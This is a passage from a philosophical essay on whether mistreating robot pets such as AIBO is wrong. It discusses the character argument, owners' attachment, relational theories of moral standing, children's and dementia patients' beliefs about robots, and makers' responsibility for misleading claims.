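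The result is some evidence that his intuition is less common than he thought, but the experiment has serious weaknesses. The three questions about the behaviour were meant to measure one thing, but their reliability score was only 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The virtue questionnaire asked about traits such as setting challenging goals, not directly about kindness or cruelty. Many of the stories also involved harm or benefit to humans. In one story about bad behaviour, a worker is injured after a man tampers with an industrial robot.

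The statistics also have a problem. Wang and colleagues found that a cubic curve best described the relationship between the two sets of ratings, and they counted this as evidence of symmetry because cubic curves are symmetrical. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about its own central point, wherever that point lies. Praise and blame would balance only if that point were neutral on both scales.

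Few of the stories were about robot animals, so we can't infer from them what people think of an owner who pats a robot dog. Even a better experiment could show only how people judge her, while Sparrow's claim is about how they should judge her. Coeckelbergh, on the other side, makes the same distinction when he suggests that if people are slow to praise kindness to robots, they should praise it more.

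### The same kick with different motives

If the character argument is right, two people can make the same movement and only one of them acts badly. An engineer might kick a robot dog to test whether it can stay up, while a sadist might kick it to see it stagger. Cappuccio and colleagues discuss a worker whose job is to kick new prototypes hard as they walk, and say that nobody should think badly of him for refusing to empathise with the machines. He has no social relationship with them, and his work requires him to stay emotionally detached. One viewer of the robot spider video was similarly forgiving, and told Yang and colleagues that the treatment was "excellent training" for a damaged robot.

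People who damage a robot for a good purpose may still have a bad motive. Strait et al. describe a 2007 video in which staff at the website DVICE tested Pleo by hitting it, smashing it against a table and strangling it until it "died". They accept that the tests had a sensible purpose, to see how the robot responded, but they think the staff's laughter showed a lack of empathy. That is possible, but people also laugh when they are embarrassed. Most participants in the hammer experiment giggled as they smashed their robots, so laughter alone is poor evidence of sadism.

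A child who throws a Furby down the stairs to hear what it will say is curious rather than cruel. It is more worrying if she hits it because she likes its cries, especially if she believes it can feel. Unlike the adult with the bat, she would then be trying to hurt something. But her character is still forming, so a parent has more reason to correct her than to condemn her.

Children may also be an exception to the claim that nobody can show virtue towards a robot. Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, compare robots to imaginary friends and objects that children treat as people. They argue that children acquire virtues partly through this kind of play, and that a robot can let them exercise affection and moral imagination. They want designers to avoid making robots that return affection as if they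 were true friends. On this view, a boy who comforts a toy cat is learning through play, so he isn't showing the lack of wisdom that an adult might show by doing the same.

The character argument applies most clearly to an adult who torments a robot because he likes to see it suffer. Even in such cases, Cappuccio and colleagues think the circumstances matter. They compare a man who collects humanlike sex robots to rape and torture them with one who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They judge the first man vicious but say we should judge the second differently, because he is trying to change.

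### The kick in Brisbane

In January 2023, a robot dog called Stampy was walking through Brisbane's Fortitude Valley, a nightlife district, at 2:30 a.m. Its owner, engineer Mark Trueno, was testing how well it could map its surroundings and avoid obstacles. In 4BC's *Woman kicks robot dog on Valley ‘training mission’ in head*, he said that a man knelt to pat the robot and a woman "made a beeline" for it and kicked it in the face. According to VICE's *$15,000 Robot Dog Walks 30 Seconds on Brisbane Street Before Someone Punts*, she kicked it again 45 minutes later. She later contacted Trueno, told him she had almost broken a toe, and offered to pay for the damage, which came to about $2,500.

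In his article about the kick, Sparrow is sympathetic to her. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggests that everyone has wanted to lash out at frustrating technology. He also suggests that, as governments and companies use more robots to watch and police people, some hostility towards robots in public places may be a sign of a healthy democracy. He concludes that thinking about character might give people a reason to control their tempers with machines, or a reason to give military and police robots "the boot".

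This is consistent with his argument. If the wrong lies in the attitude behind a kick, then a kick that expresses opposition to surveillance is not cruel, although it might be reckless or illegal. But nothing suggests that the woman in Brisbane was protesting. Trueno guessed that she "probably just thought it was funny", and Stampy wasn't being used for policing.

It isn't clear that she was cruel either. Trueno said that the robot, which weighs up to 20 kilograms, barely moved, so she had little appearance of suffering to enjoy. Her behaviour looks more like drunken bravado, if she was drunk, or indifference to other people's property. We can be most sure that she was at fault for damaging Trueno's property, and she would have been equally at fault if she had kicked his laptop. Even if the character argument is correct, it can be hard to apply to strangers, because we usually see what they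 do without knowing why.

Trueno had offered a $500 reward for information. He told VICE it seemed more appropriate to give the money to a shelter for "actually abused animals".

### Cruelty in fiction and games

If enjoying acted-out suffering is a vice, many people seem to have it, since they read about murders, watch horror films and shoot screaming enemies in games. Sparrow largely accepts this implication. He holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical, and says that someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder in true crime books may be vicious.

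Whether this is too severe depends on what people enjoy. A reader of detective stories usually likes the puzzle, and would like it almost as much if the crime were a theft. People who watch horror films often enjoy being frightened on behalf of the victim, which requires some sympathy. A player may just want to win. None of them has to take pleasure in suffering, so Sparrow can criticise the man with the bat without criticising all of them.

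Slapstick is a harder case because the victim's pain is part of the joke. A cartoon cat flattened by an anvil is funny, but most viewers would stop laughing if they learned that a real cat had been hurt to make the film. Their enjoyment depends on nobody being hurt, and the same may be true of people who laugh when a robot dog falls over. But a man who would be even more pleased if the robot turned out to be a real dog is plainly cruel.

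A person might enjoy a robot's cries because they sound like pain, but be horrified if the pain were real. Sparrow's argument implies that this person is vicious too. Yet when Sparrow criticises the cruel-habits argument, he writes that most people can tell fantasy from reality and may enjoy pretend violence while rejecting real violence. If this person rejects real cruelty, their character differs in an important way from a sadist's, and any flaw they have seems small.

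### Does a flaw make the act wrong?

Even if beating a robot dog shows that a man is cruel, it doesn't follow that he isn't allowed to do it. A man who secretly gloats when a colleague fails is mean-spirited, but he doesn't break any obligation to her. Someone who gives money to a hospital only to humiliate a rival is still entitled to give it, despite his bad motive.

A virtue ethicist could reply that a wrong act is simply one that a virtuous person would not do. On this view, the donation is permissible because a generous person might also have made it, for a better reason. The same is true of the engineer's kick. But a kind person would have no reason to beat a robot dog to pieces for the sake of its cries, because the only point of doing so is to enjoy them. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that we can criticise what the man does as well as his character.

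Coeckelbergh doubts that character can matter so much on its own. He imagines a totally isolated person who can't affect the world, and asks whether it would make sense to call such a person virtuous. The man in the locked garage is almost as isolated. But Coeckelbergh's case is puzzling mainly because nobody could find out what the isolated person was like, whereas anyone who opened the garage door would learn something about the man with the bat.

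Still, if this is a wrong, it is an unusual one, because the robot can't complain, no one else has lost anything, and there is nobody to whom the man could apologise. Sparrow claims only that we have reason to criticise the man. Cappuccio and colleagues don't support general prohibitions, because they think no rule could specify in advance when destroying a robot is vicious. They do not want to censor what adults do with their robots in private, and would rather influence people through good examples, etiquette and how companies design robots. They think a person who keeps abusing robots may need advice or counselling, but they leave open what sanctions, if any, should follow if he continues.

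## Does an owner's attachment give a robot pet protection?

The man in the locked garage owns his robot dog, and nobody else cares what happens to it, but most robot pets matter to somebody. If a visitor smashes a woman's AIBO, he wrongs her by damaging her property, even though the AIBO feels nothing. If she loves the robot, he also wrongs her by taking away something that money may not replace. It is less clear whether love for a robot can restrict what its owner may do, or give the robot any claim of its own.

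### The price of Lila

Genie Boutchia, the AIBO owner who felt guilty about her robot Lila, had a buyer ready to pay $850 but decided not to sell, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Lila was evidently worth more to her than the money, so a vandal who smashed the robot and gave her $850 would still have left her worse off, just as paying for the paper wouldn't make up for burning a family photograph. An owner who thinks of her AIBO as a gadget would lose little more than its price.

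Sparrow thinks love for a robot pet rests on a delusion, but even if he is right, the owner's grief is real and nobody else has permission to cause it. Strangers can care about a robot too. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) recalls hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that lost its head and arms to vandals in Philadelphia. People wrote online about "poor HitchBOT", though most of them had probably never met it. Their sadness matters, but much less than the loss to someone who lived with a robot for years.

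Attachment can also protect a robot from its owner, if somebody else loves it. A care home may own a robot cat that a resident strokes every afternoon. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* describes a study in which some people who shared robot pets in a group became jealous and hesitated to hand them over. If a manager threw such a cat into a bin in front of the resident who loved it, he would treat the resident badly, even though he damaged no one else's property. A father who smashes his own AIBO in front of the daughter who adores it also treats her badly.

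An owner's attachment gives a robot pet no protection when nobody else is involved. If Boutchia had smashed Lila in a temper, only she would have lost something she loved. If she had already stopped loving Lila, there would have been no attachment to protect. Peter Danielson, an ethicist at the University of British Columbia, told the Monitor that putting a robotic kitten in a microwave is foolish but "not morally forbidden". He would presumably make an exception for somebody else's kitten, but attachment gives no reason to disagree with him when the owner does it to a kitten nobody else loves.

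### Neglect without needs

Boutchia felt that she was neglecting Lila. A neglected dog becomes hungry, lonely or ill, but on DeGrazia's account Lila had no interests that neglect could harm.

Boutchia's guilt may have been a habit carried over from how people treat living pets. Or she may have been sorry to lose interest in something she had once enjoyed, as people sometimes are about a piano they no longer play. That feeling is reasonable, but closer to regret than guilt, because she had not let anybody down.

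Some people buy robot pets because they can neglect them. PETA's spokeswoman Lisa Lange told the Monitor that choosing a robot over a real animal was "a step in the right direction", because it showed the buyer recognised she was not up to the commitment. Many of the single older people in *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* preferred LOVOT, a companion robot, to real pets, which need more attention and are more of a responsibility. A duty to keep robot pets entertained would take away part of what these owners value.

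Feeling such a duty can also do harm. The review of robot pets in dementia care mentions people who turned down a robot cat because they did not want to be responsible for it. One man asked for a cage and collar for his robot pet and became frustrated by the responsibility he thought he had, although the robot needed nothing from him.

Neglect can still wrong a person. If a mother promises her son she will look after his AIBO while he is away and then leaves it in a cupboard, she breaks her promise to him. The psychologist Peter Kahn thinks a real animal's needs teach children that their own desires don't always come first, and that a robot can't replace this. He may be right, but that is a reason for children to spend time with real animals, not for Boutchia to play with Lila.

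### Four arguments about a Kantian dog

Coeckelbergh tries to show how much protection a robot can have without any moral status of its own. He imagines a "Kantian dog", an animal that we assume, as Kant did, has no direct claim on us. He then asks what reasons would remain for not shooting it, and whether they also apply to robots. He finds four reasons, and thinks any one of them is enough to give a robot what he calls indirect moral standing, which means that people have indirect duties concerning it.

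1. People are social. If others would regard someone who tortured a robot as a bad person, that is a reason not to torture it.
2. People have feelings. If a patient takes comfort in a care robot, others should not hit it, out of respect for the patient.
3. People play and work together with robots. If the shared activity is good, destroying the robot harms the person who takes part in it, as harming a guide dog harms its blind owner.
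4. People have doubts. If a user seriously doubts whether a robot is a mere thing, it is safer to treat it as though it may matter.

The first argument is close to Sparrow's, but Coeckelbergh makes virtue depend partly on how other people judge it. This is a weakness, because the argument would give robot dogs no protection in a town where everyone found it funny to kick them. A man who kicked one there to hear it cry would still be as cruel as he would be anywhere else.

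The second argument is the most useful for robot pets and explains the cases of the care-home cat and the daughter's AIBO. The third protects a robot because somebody benefits from using it. It would apply equally to a blind person's white cane, so it has little to do with the robot's resemblance to an animal. The fourth differs because it concerns doubt about whether the robot matters for its own sake.

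Coeckelbergh accepts that his arguments could also protect an ordinary teddy bear, but he thinks they are stronger for an interactive robot, which is more likely to invite attachment, empathy or cruelty. He treats moral standing as a matter of degree, so a robot that few people care about, and that nobody seriously thinks might have standing, would have very little. He leaves open whether a robot could have direct standing, though he doesn't see how it could.

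### Can the robot be the victim?

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, argues for the stronger claim that people can wrong robots. The university's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says* gives the example of an owner in a bad mood who kicks a robotic pet down the stairs. On Jecker's view, the owner might wrong the pet itself. She suggests that people's relationships with social robots may be highly valuable, and that this could justify treating the robots with respect for contributing to those relationships, even if they lack consciousness.

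She supports this with ideas from outside the Western tradition. In Shinto, a Japanese belief system, spirits can inhabit things that Westerners consider inanimate, including robots. She also draws on an environmental philosophy inspired by Nepal's Sherpas, who revere the Himalayas, and asks people to consider how they relate to a majestic mountain or a sky full of stars.

Jecker's comparison with a mountain is helpful but doesn't establish her conclusion. A person may value a mountain for its own sake and think it would be terrible to blow it up, without thinking that the explosion would wrong the mountain. A robot pet could be valuable in the same way. A wedding ring also contributes to a valued relationship, and someone who throws it into the sea may wrong a husband or wife but not the ring. Jecker needs another reason to think that mistreating a robot wrongs the robot itself. Shinto could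 provide one, but only for people who believe that a spirit inhabits the robot.

In *Two Steps Forward*, a reply to a critic, Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022) defend an account of personhood based on the African idea of ubuntu, which emphasises social relations. They hold that it matters morally if a social robot is deeply involved in relationships with human beings. They describe this view as human-centred because they place no value on a robot's relationships with other robots or with animals, so a robot cat would gain no moral importance by comforting a lonely dog.

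Even their account seems to require more than human affection, at least for a robot to count as a person. They deny that Adam, an intelligent robot in a novel by Ian McEwan, is a person, partly because he cannot form close ties with anyone. A Joy for All cat can't either, however much its owner loves it.

### Gunkel's challenge to inner properties

Asking whether a robot has the right capacities may be a mistake. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the usual method as a three-step argument: some property, such as sentience, is enough for moral status; a certain being has that property; so that being has moral status.

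Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object to basing moral status on a being's properties, because people can be wrong about which properties matter and which beings have them. They also think people respond to an animal or a machine before they find the properties that seem to justify their response. Gunkel takes this idea from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that an encounter with another person demands a response before any theory about what that person is. Levinas was writing about humans, and Gunkel extends the idea to robots. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* calls Gunkel's approach direct, because the robot's status comes from the encounter with it, whereas Coeckelbergh's indirect approach relies on the robot's value to people.

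The experiments with George, the robot in the stabbing story, slightly support Gunkel, because people's view of the act seems to have influenced their view of what George was like inside. But they are also a reason for caution, because the properties people attribute to a robot after judging the act may not be there.

Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, accepts that people don't usually work out what a being is like before deciding how to treat it, but he thinks its mental properties help determine how they *should* treat it. This seems right. Malebranche and his followers treated dogs as machines, which was wrong because the dogs could feel.

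Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they want to keep properties but consider them as they appear to people in a social setting. Yet a cat that hid its pain well would seem to have a weaker claim to protection than a whimpering Pleo. They could reply that what a vet discovers is part of how the cat appears to us. That would restore the cat's claim, but only because the vet had found out something about the cat itself.

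### A relationship with one party

One objection is that a robot can't return its owner's love. Nyholm et al. (2023) report two versions in *Social Robots and Society*. Van Wynsberghe argues that a robot can't take part in a truly reciprocal relationship, so one that appears reciprocal is deceptive. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue that a relationship is meaningful only between beings capable of affection and concern for each other. Sætra (2021) adds, in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, that supporters of robot rights speak of relations but consider only how humans perceive and treat the robot.

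Coeckelbergh can accept all of this. In his second argument, the patient who loves the care robot is the one who matters, and her feelings can be hurt whether or not the robot loves her back. The objection is much more damaging to Jecker, who needs the relationship to be valuable enough that the robot itself can be wronged. She could reply that parents love newborn babies who can't yet love them back, but a baby has interests of its own whether or not anyone loves it.

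The sociologist James Hughes asked, in comments to the Monitor, why a person in a vegetative state would deserve respect if AIBO deserves none because it lacks self-awareness and deep desires. Some reasons are that the person once had wishes about how others should treat her, that doctors can be wrong about whether she still feels anything, and that her family loves her. Lila never had any wishes, so only the reason based on a family's love could apply to her.

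### When the love runs out

If a robot's moral standing comes from someone's affection, the robot loses that standing when the affection ends. Sætra presents the relational view with a dilemma. A person who bonds with one Paro, the robot seal, may have responsibilities towards that Paro and no other. Or every Paro may have standing because people are *able* to bond with Paros. The second option is more stable, but it makes standing depend on the robot's properties, which the relational view was supposed to avoid. Sætra also mentions a child's security blanket and the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. These have standing too if one person's affection is enough. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whose affection counts.

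Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral status is a social fact, maintained by a shared language and culture, so it doesn't change with each person's mood. But this doesn't help robot pets much. When Kahn and Batya Friedman studied AIBO owners in an online chatroom, fewer than 10 per cent of those who shared their feelings indicated that their robot had rights or could be blamed for what it did. The study captured only what owners chose to post. Still, if moral status depends on how a community regards a thing, AIBO apparently had little, even among people who were fond of it.

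Coeckelbergh also suggests that imagination can extend concern beyond the things people already love, so an entity could have indirect standing now if we can imagine caring about it. This protection could outlast an owner's attachment, but it would cover far too many things, because people can imagine caring about almost anything, including a volleyball.

It may not be a problem that a robot's protection ends when people stop caring about it. There seems to be nothing wrong with recycling a broken AIBO that nobody cares about, though it would be monstrous to say the same about a dog.

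### Animals nobody loves

If moral status came from relationships alone, a stray dog that no one loves might have little or none, and so might the pigs that most people eat but never meet. Sætra notes a similar long-standing criticism of care ethics, which bases morality on caring relationships and has trouble extending rights to strangers.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that their view can be used to criticise how people treat farmed animals. Industrial farming defines animals as raw materials, and they think language, technology and the absence of social relations turn animals from a "who" into a "what". They want people to face the animal and question the conditions that exclude it from moral concern.

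This describes well how people ignore pigs, but it doesn't explain why they should pay attention to the pig rather than to the tractor outside. The obvious reason is that the pig can suffer. Danielson similarly asks why anyone should treat a piece of plastic that looks like a kitten better than a pig, which is sentient and intelligent. Coeckelbergh objects that the usual method examines a being from a distance, without any concrete relation to it. That distance helps unloved animals, because a person who has never met a pig in another country can still conclude that it ought not to suffer.

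Coeckelbergh's four arguments avoid this problem because he uses them to supplement any moral standing a being has in its own right. A pig keeps whatever protection its sentience gives it, and gets some more if someone loves it. The problem remains for anyone who wants relationships to replace sentience altogether.

### What an owner still has to consider

In the cases of Lila, the care-home cat and the daughter's AIBO, the duty is to a person who would lose something or be upset, so these cases do not depend on the relational view. According to Coeckelbergh, Joanna Bryson argues that robots are property and therefore place no moral obligations on us, but even she could accept these duties.

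An owner's attachment gives a robot pet only limited protection. A care home may throw away a robot cat that has become a source of infection, even if a resident loves it, and a father doesn't have to pay for repairs to an AIBO for the rest of his daughter's childhood. But the home's manager can explain what is happening and find a replacement, and the father can let his daughter say goodbye. *Are friends electric?* describes a ceremony that a Buddhist temple in Japan held in 2015 for AIBO robot dogs awaiting dismantling. Priests there routinely hold similar ceremonies for dead pets. The ceremony may have comforted the AIBOs' owners, although the robots gained nothing from it.

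## What difference does public confusion about robots make?

An owner who brings her broken AIBO to a temple may know that it never felt anything. Other people are less sure, and some believe that robot animals can be happy, hungry or in pain. If somebody kicks a robot dog in front of a person who believes this, the kick may be wrong because of that belief, even though the belief is false. How often this matters depends on how many people hold such beliefs, and how firmly.

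### What children think about AIBO

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2004) gave 80 children, aged from almost three to just over six, an AIBO and a stuffed dog of about the same size. The children played with each dog for two or three minutes, then answered questions while they kept playing. The interviewer asked some of the children whether AIBO could feel happy or would eat a dog biscuit. She asked others whether it was OK to hit AIBO, or to leave it alone for a week. The researchers also filmed the children and counted what they did.

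| What the children said or did | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was alive, or could die | 25% | 20% |
| Said it had mental states, such as feeling happy | 66% | 64% |
| Gave it moral standing | 63% | 67% |
| Flinched or acted warily | 143 times | Once |
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 times | 180 times |
| Handled it roughly, thumped it or threw it | 39 times | 184 times |

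Although 66 per cent of the small children said AIBO had a mind, nearly as many said the same about the stuffed dog, so many of them were probably pretending, as children do with dolls. But they also flinched when AIBO moved and expected it to respond to them, which suggests more than pretence. Kahn and colleagues take the flinching as evidence that the children thought AIBO could be a threat, though a child may also flinch from a remote-controlled car that starts without warning.

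Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002) that AIBO, a robot dog, could be "confusing the boundaries between what's real and imaginary". The children stroked AIBO's back and petted it behind the ears, but they often tossed the stuffed dog or sat on it. They may have thought that AIBO would mind, or they may just have been careful with something hard that moved by itself. In the interview, they gave the two dogs much the same moral standing, so their answers about hitting were a poor guide to how they treated the dogs.

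Kahn and colleagues suspect that the questions are part of the problem. Asking whether AIBO is alive may be like showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow.

Older children know more about both dogs and machines. Melson, Kahn and colleagues observed 72 children aged 7 to 15 with an AIBO and a live Australian Shepherd (*Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, 2009). Over 60 per cent said that AIBO had mental states, though more said this of the live dog. According to Jarrett (*What do children make of robot dogs?*, 2009), the children were no more likely to say it was okay to hit AIBO than to hit the real dog.

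Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) report in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that, across the moral questions, 76 per cent of the children gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86 per cent for the live dog. They warn that these figures are hard to interpret. Two of the five questions asked whether it would be OK to destroy AIBO, or throw it in the garbage, if the child no longer liked it. A child might say no to the same questions about an expensive computer, simply because it would be a waste.

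Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, compared robots with humans instead of dogs. They showed preschoolers in China pictures of a vehicle heading towards human or robot characters and asked whether to divert it towards others. In one study, with 36 children aged five or six on average, the characters had either followed or broken rules such as queuing, and the children rated their decisions about humans and robots as about equally appropriate. In the other study, the characters had behaved morally or immorally. The children thought it more appropriate to save an immoral human than an immoral robot, but made no such distinction between moral humans and moral robots.

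Zeng and colleagues call the contrast between the two studies suggestive because it fell short of statistical significance. It is weak evidence that preschoolers sometimes put humans first when lives are at stake. Children could do that and still believe that robots feel, just as many adults would save a stranger before a dog while believing that dogs feel.

### Owners and other adults

In *Dogs or Robots*, Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004) found that adults thought AIBO was more like a machine than a dog. Children thought it was more like a dog, and pointing out the features that define a robot did not change their minds.

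AIBO's owners were somewhat less matter-of-fact. *Hardware companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analysed 6,438 messages from online AIBO forums. It found that 75 per cent described AIBO as technology, 60 per cent credited it with mental states, and 59 per cent described some social rapport with it. Only 12 per cent of postings mentioned moral standing, even on a broad definition that included deserving respect or care. One owner recalled being fascinated at first by the technology of an AIBO called Spaz, but later came to see the robot as a pal and part of the family.

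Remarks like this are weak evidence of confusion. People say their car hates cold mornings without believing it hates anything, and the owner of Spaz clearly knew Spaz was a robot.

Researchers have also surveyed people's beliefs more directly, though usually about AI in general. In 2021, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, found that 18 per cent of US respondents thought some artificial sentience already existed, and about 42 per cent were unsure whether it was possible. Someone may believe that a chatbot feels without believing that a toy cat does, so these figures don't measure how many people are confused about robot pets. The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. In the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, expressed less moral concern for AI than people recruited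 by the polling company Ipsos, even after the researchers allowed for demographics.

Sony encouraged its customers to think that AIBO had feelings. Sparrow quotes promotional text that described AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" rather than a toy. He took the wording from a website about robots and attributed it to a corporate source. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the claim prompted University of Washington researchers to deny in one of their studies that AIBO had emotions.

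Some buyers might understandably have believed Sony. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* explains that AIBO's behaviour looked neither mechanical nor random. Much like a real dog, AIBO would probably offer a paw if someone held out a hand, but it might hesitate or ignore the hand, depending on what had happened to it recently.

### Injured cats that nobody injured

Some people with dementia confuse robot pets with living animals. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, describes a woman who asked whether a Joy for All cat was injured, because she had never seen it jump or walk. Others thought it was hurt because its body felt hard, or took its meowing as a sign of pain or hunger. Someone called a toy dog "dead, poor old sod" when it moved without responding to anybody.

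These individual remarks show that a person can see mistreatment where there has been none, though not how common such mistakes are. Nobody had hurt the cat that never jumped, but the woman thinks it is injured. If a care worker tidies up at the end of a shift by dropping it into a cupboard, the woman sees her abandon a wounded animal.

### When somebody is watching

A person who knows that a robot dog is a machine may wince when it staggers. Someone who believes it is a suffering animal that nobody is helping has a further reason to be upset. Her distress is real even though the robot isn't suffering, so anyone who foresees that distress has a reason not to kick the robot in front of her.

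This reason has limits, because onlookers' false beliefs don't entitle them to stop everything that upsets them. If a girl believes that mowing hurts the grass, her father may still mow the lawn, but he could explain that grass doesn't feel pain, and mow while she is at school. Similarly, engineers who test a robot dog beside a nursery could move behind a fence. Offence is a weaker reason than distress, since an adult who only disapproves of kicking robots can look away, and people are free to do many things that others find distasteful. Neither offence nor distress counts against mistreating a robot in private, where no one else can see it.

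Onlookers may also learn from how other people react to the kick. If a four-year-old thinks a robot dog can feel, and sees a man kick it while the other adults laugh, she may conclude that people can hurt animals and get away with it. Sweeney objected that a child would draw this kind of lesson only if she thought robots were like people or animals. Some small children apparently do think so, so the objection is less convincing when applied to them than to adults.

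The way children treated the stuffed dog is somewhat reassuring, though. They said that it had feelings too but still thumped it on the floor, and few parents worry that a child who sees this will think it's fine to thump a puppy. Nobody seems to have tested whether children who see someone kick a robot dog and go unpunished come to think differently about real dogs.

Punishing the man could make the confusion worse. A child who hears adults scold him for hurting the robot has more reason to think that robots can be hurt. Peter Danielson, the ethicist who called microwaving a robotic kitten foolish but not forbidden, warned in The Christian Science Monitor that adults who build taboos around toys lose their moral authority with a technologically minded child who says "That's stupid."

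It would be better to tell the child that the robot is a machine and that nobody may do this to a real dog. She may not believe the first part. Constantinescu and colleagues report that telling children that robots are "mere mechanisms" seems to have little effect on whether the children attribute mental states to robots. But she can learn the rule about real dogs even if she still thinks the robot is sad.

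### Trying to hurt something that feels

Sometimes the confused person is the one who hits the robot. Suppose Tom believes his AIBO feels pain, perhaps because an advertisement told him it had real emotions, and he hits it on the nose to make it suffer. The AIBO Sony was selling in 2004 would appear hurt by this and learn not to repeat certain behaviour, so Tom would not discover his mistake from its reaction. He hurts nobody, but only because he is wrong about how AIBO works.

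What Tom does is wrong even if nobody sees it and he never touches a real dog. He has tried to torture something, just as a man who shoots a pillow he mistakes for his enemy has tried to kill someone. This criticism doesn't depend on Sparrow's controversial claim that enjoying acted-out suffering is cruel, because Tom thinks the suffering is real.

Most people's beliefs are less definite than Tom's. Someone who hits AIBO for fun, thinking that it probably feels nothing but might, is reckless rather than cruel. How reckless he is depends on how seriously he takes the possibility that it feels something. A vague thought that machines might one day have feelings is hardly enough to make someone blameworthy for dropping a Furby.

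Oddly, this reason applies less to people the better they understand robots. If Tom learns from a book about AIBO's software that the robot can't feel pain, and he keeps hitting it, he is no longer trying to cause pain, although the character argument may still apply to him. If he stops because hitting a thing that can't feel is no fun, that confirms how bad his original motive was.

It would also be unfair to judge small children and people with dementia the way we judge Tom. A three-year-old who says that AIBO gets sad, then bangs the robot's head on the floor, may not be sure whether she is pretending. A resident who strikes a robot cat because its sudden movement frightened her is defending herself, whatever she thinks it is.

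### "It's only a robot"

"It's only a robot" is a reasonable excuse for kicking AIBO if it means that AIBO can't feel. But someone who mistakenly believes that AIBO can feel may take it to mean that AIBO's feelings don't matter because it is a robot. She then learns that some beings that suffer don't count, and the same reasoning could excuse kicking a dog because "it's only a dog."

James Hughes, the sociologist who compared AIBO with a person in a vegetative state, similarly feared that people who look down on a robot animal might come to look down on some humans in the same way, as he told The Christian Science Monitor. The danger here is that people accept a bad principle, which could happen after hearing it once, while the cruel-habits argument is about people growing used to ignoring cries.

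People who know the difference between robots and dogs can easily keep an excuse for mistreating robots from extending to dogs. One viewer of the robot spider video told Yang and colleagues that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". That reasoning doesn't excuse hurting dogs, because dogs do feel pain. It becomes dangerous only if people start to doubt that they do. Malebranche persuaded himself that dogs cry without pain at a time when no machine could whimper like a dog. Someone who grows up with toys that whimper without pain might more easily make the same mistake.

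Studies of children show little sign so far that they treat robot pets and live ones as interchangeable. Melson and colleagues found that children spent more time touching and staying close to a live dog than AIBO. But that was only one session each, so it can't show what years with robot pets would do. An adult who wants to be safe can explain to a child that AIBO doesn't mind being mistreated because it can't feel anything, but that a cat does mind.

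### Who should clear up the confusion?

The person who kicks a robot usually did nothing to cause other people's false beliefs about it. If a company told them that the robot had real emotions, it seems unfair to make him restrict what he does because they believed it. The company can also correct those beliefs much more easily, since it can correct an advertisement once for every buyer, while he would have to find out what each passer-by believes.

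A person who mistreats a robot still has some responsibility when he can see who is present. A man who beats an AIBO in front of a sobbing toddler can't excuse himself by blaming Sony, because he could stop. And if he is confused himself, like Tom, the advertisement explains why he believes the robot can feel pain, but not why he wants to cause it.

How much blame makers deserve depends partly on what counts as deception. Constantinescu and colleagues quote a definition by Sharkey and Sharkey on which deception occurs whenever a robot's appearance and programming create the illusion that it is sentient or cares about its user. By this definition, a company could deceive people without meaning to. The definition fits the dementia cases well, since the woman with the Joy for All cat could have been deceived even if nobody told her anything false. But it is too broad to be a test of blame, because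 almost any purring toy will fool somebody. Sony's claim about real emotions differs because it could mislead customers who would otherwise have understood AIBO.

Constantinescu and colleagues would divide the responsibility among developers, marketers and the parents or tutors who supervise a child. That seems sensible for children. In a care home, the staff and relatives who choose the robot are the ones who can notice when a resident thinks the robot is hurt.

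### Sparrow's case against robot pets

In 2002, Sparrow argued that makers of robot pets could do wrong even without making false claims. He thought it unethical to design the robots as companions if this encourages people to delude themselves. His argument started from what is valuable about living with an animal. Companions share experiences, but AIBO has none. People also love their pets partly because their pets love them back, so Sparrow concluded that nobody could love a robot in this way without believing, at some level, that it returned the feeling. If an owner insists that she knows it is a machine and loves it as she would a dog, he thinks she must unconsciously hold mistaken beliefs.

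Sparrow held that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He called it a weak duty and allowed that some self-deception is harmless or even good, but he thought the duty forbids devoting time and energy to a worthless relationship because of a delusion. He judged makers more severely than owners because a company that intends or foresees an owner's delusion wrongs her, while an owner who loves her robot may only be foolish.

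Sparrow supported this with an imaginary virtual reality machine. A family connects its grandparents to the machine, and they enjoy virtual dances and skiing trips while lying in a drab nursing home room. The grandparents are delighted, but Sparrow thinks few people would find this a satisfactory answer to their loneliness.

This argument gives no reason to protect the robot for its own sake. Sparrow wrote that the only feelings appropriate towards a robot are those that would suit a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. On that view, a person who spares AIBO a kick out of pity is closer to the error than an engineer who kicks it without a thought. Sparrow later claimed that cruelty to robots is a vice, which is a reason not to torment AIBO but doesn't depend on pity for it.

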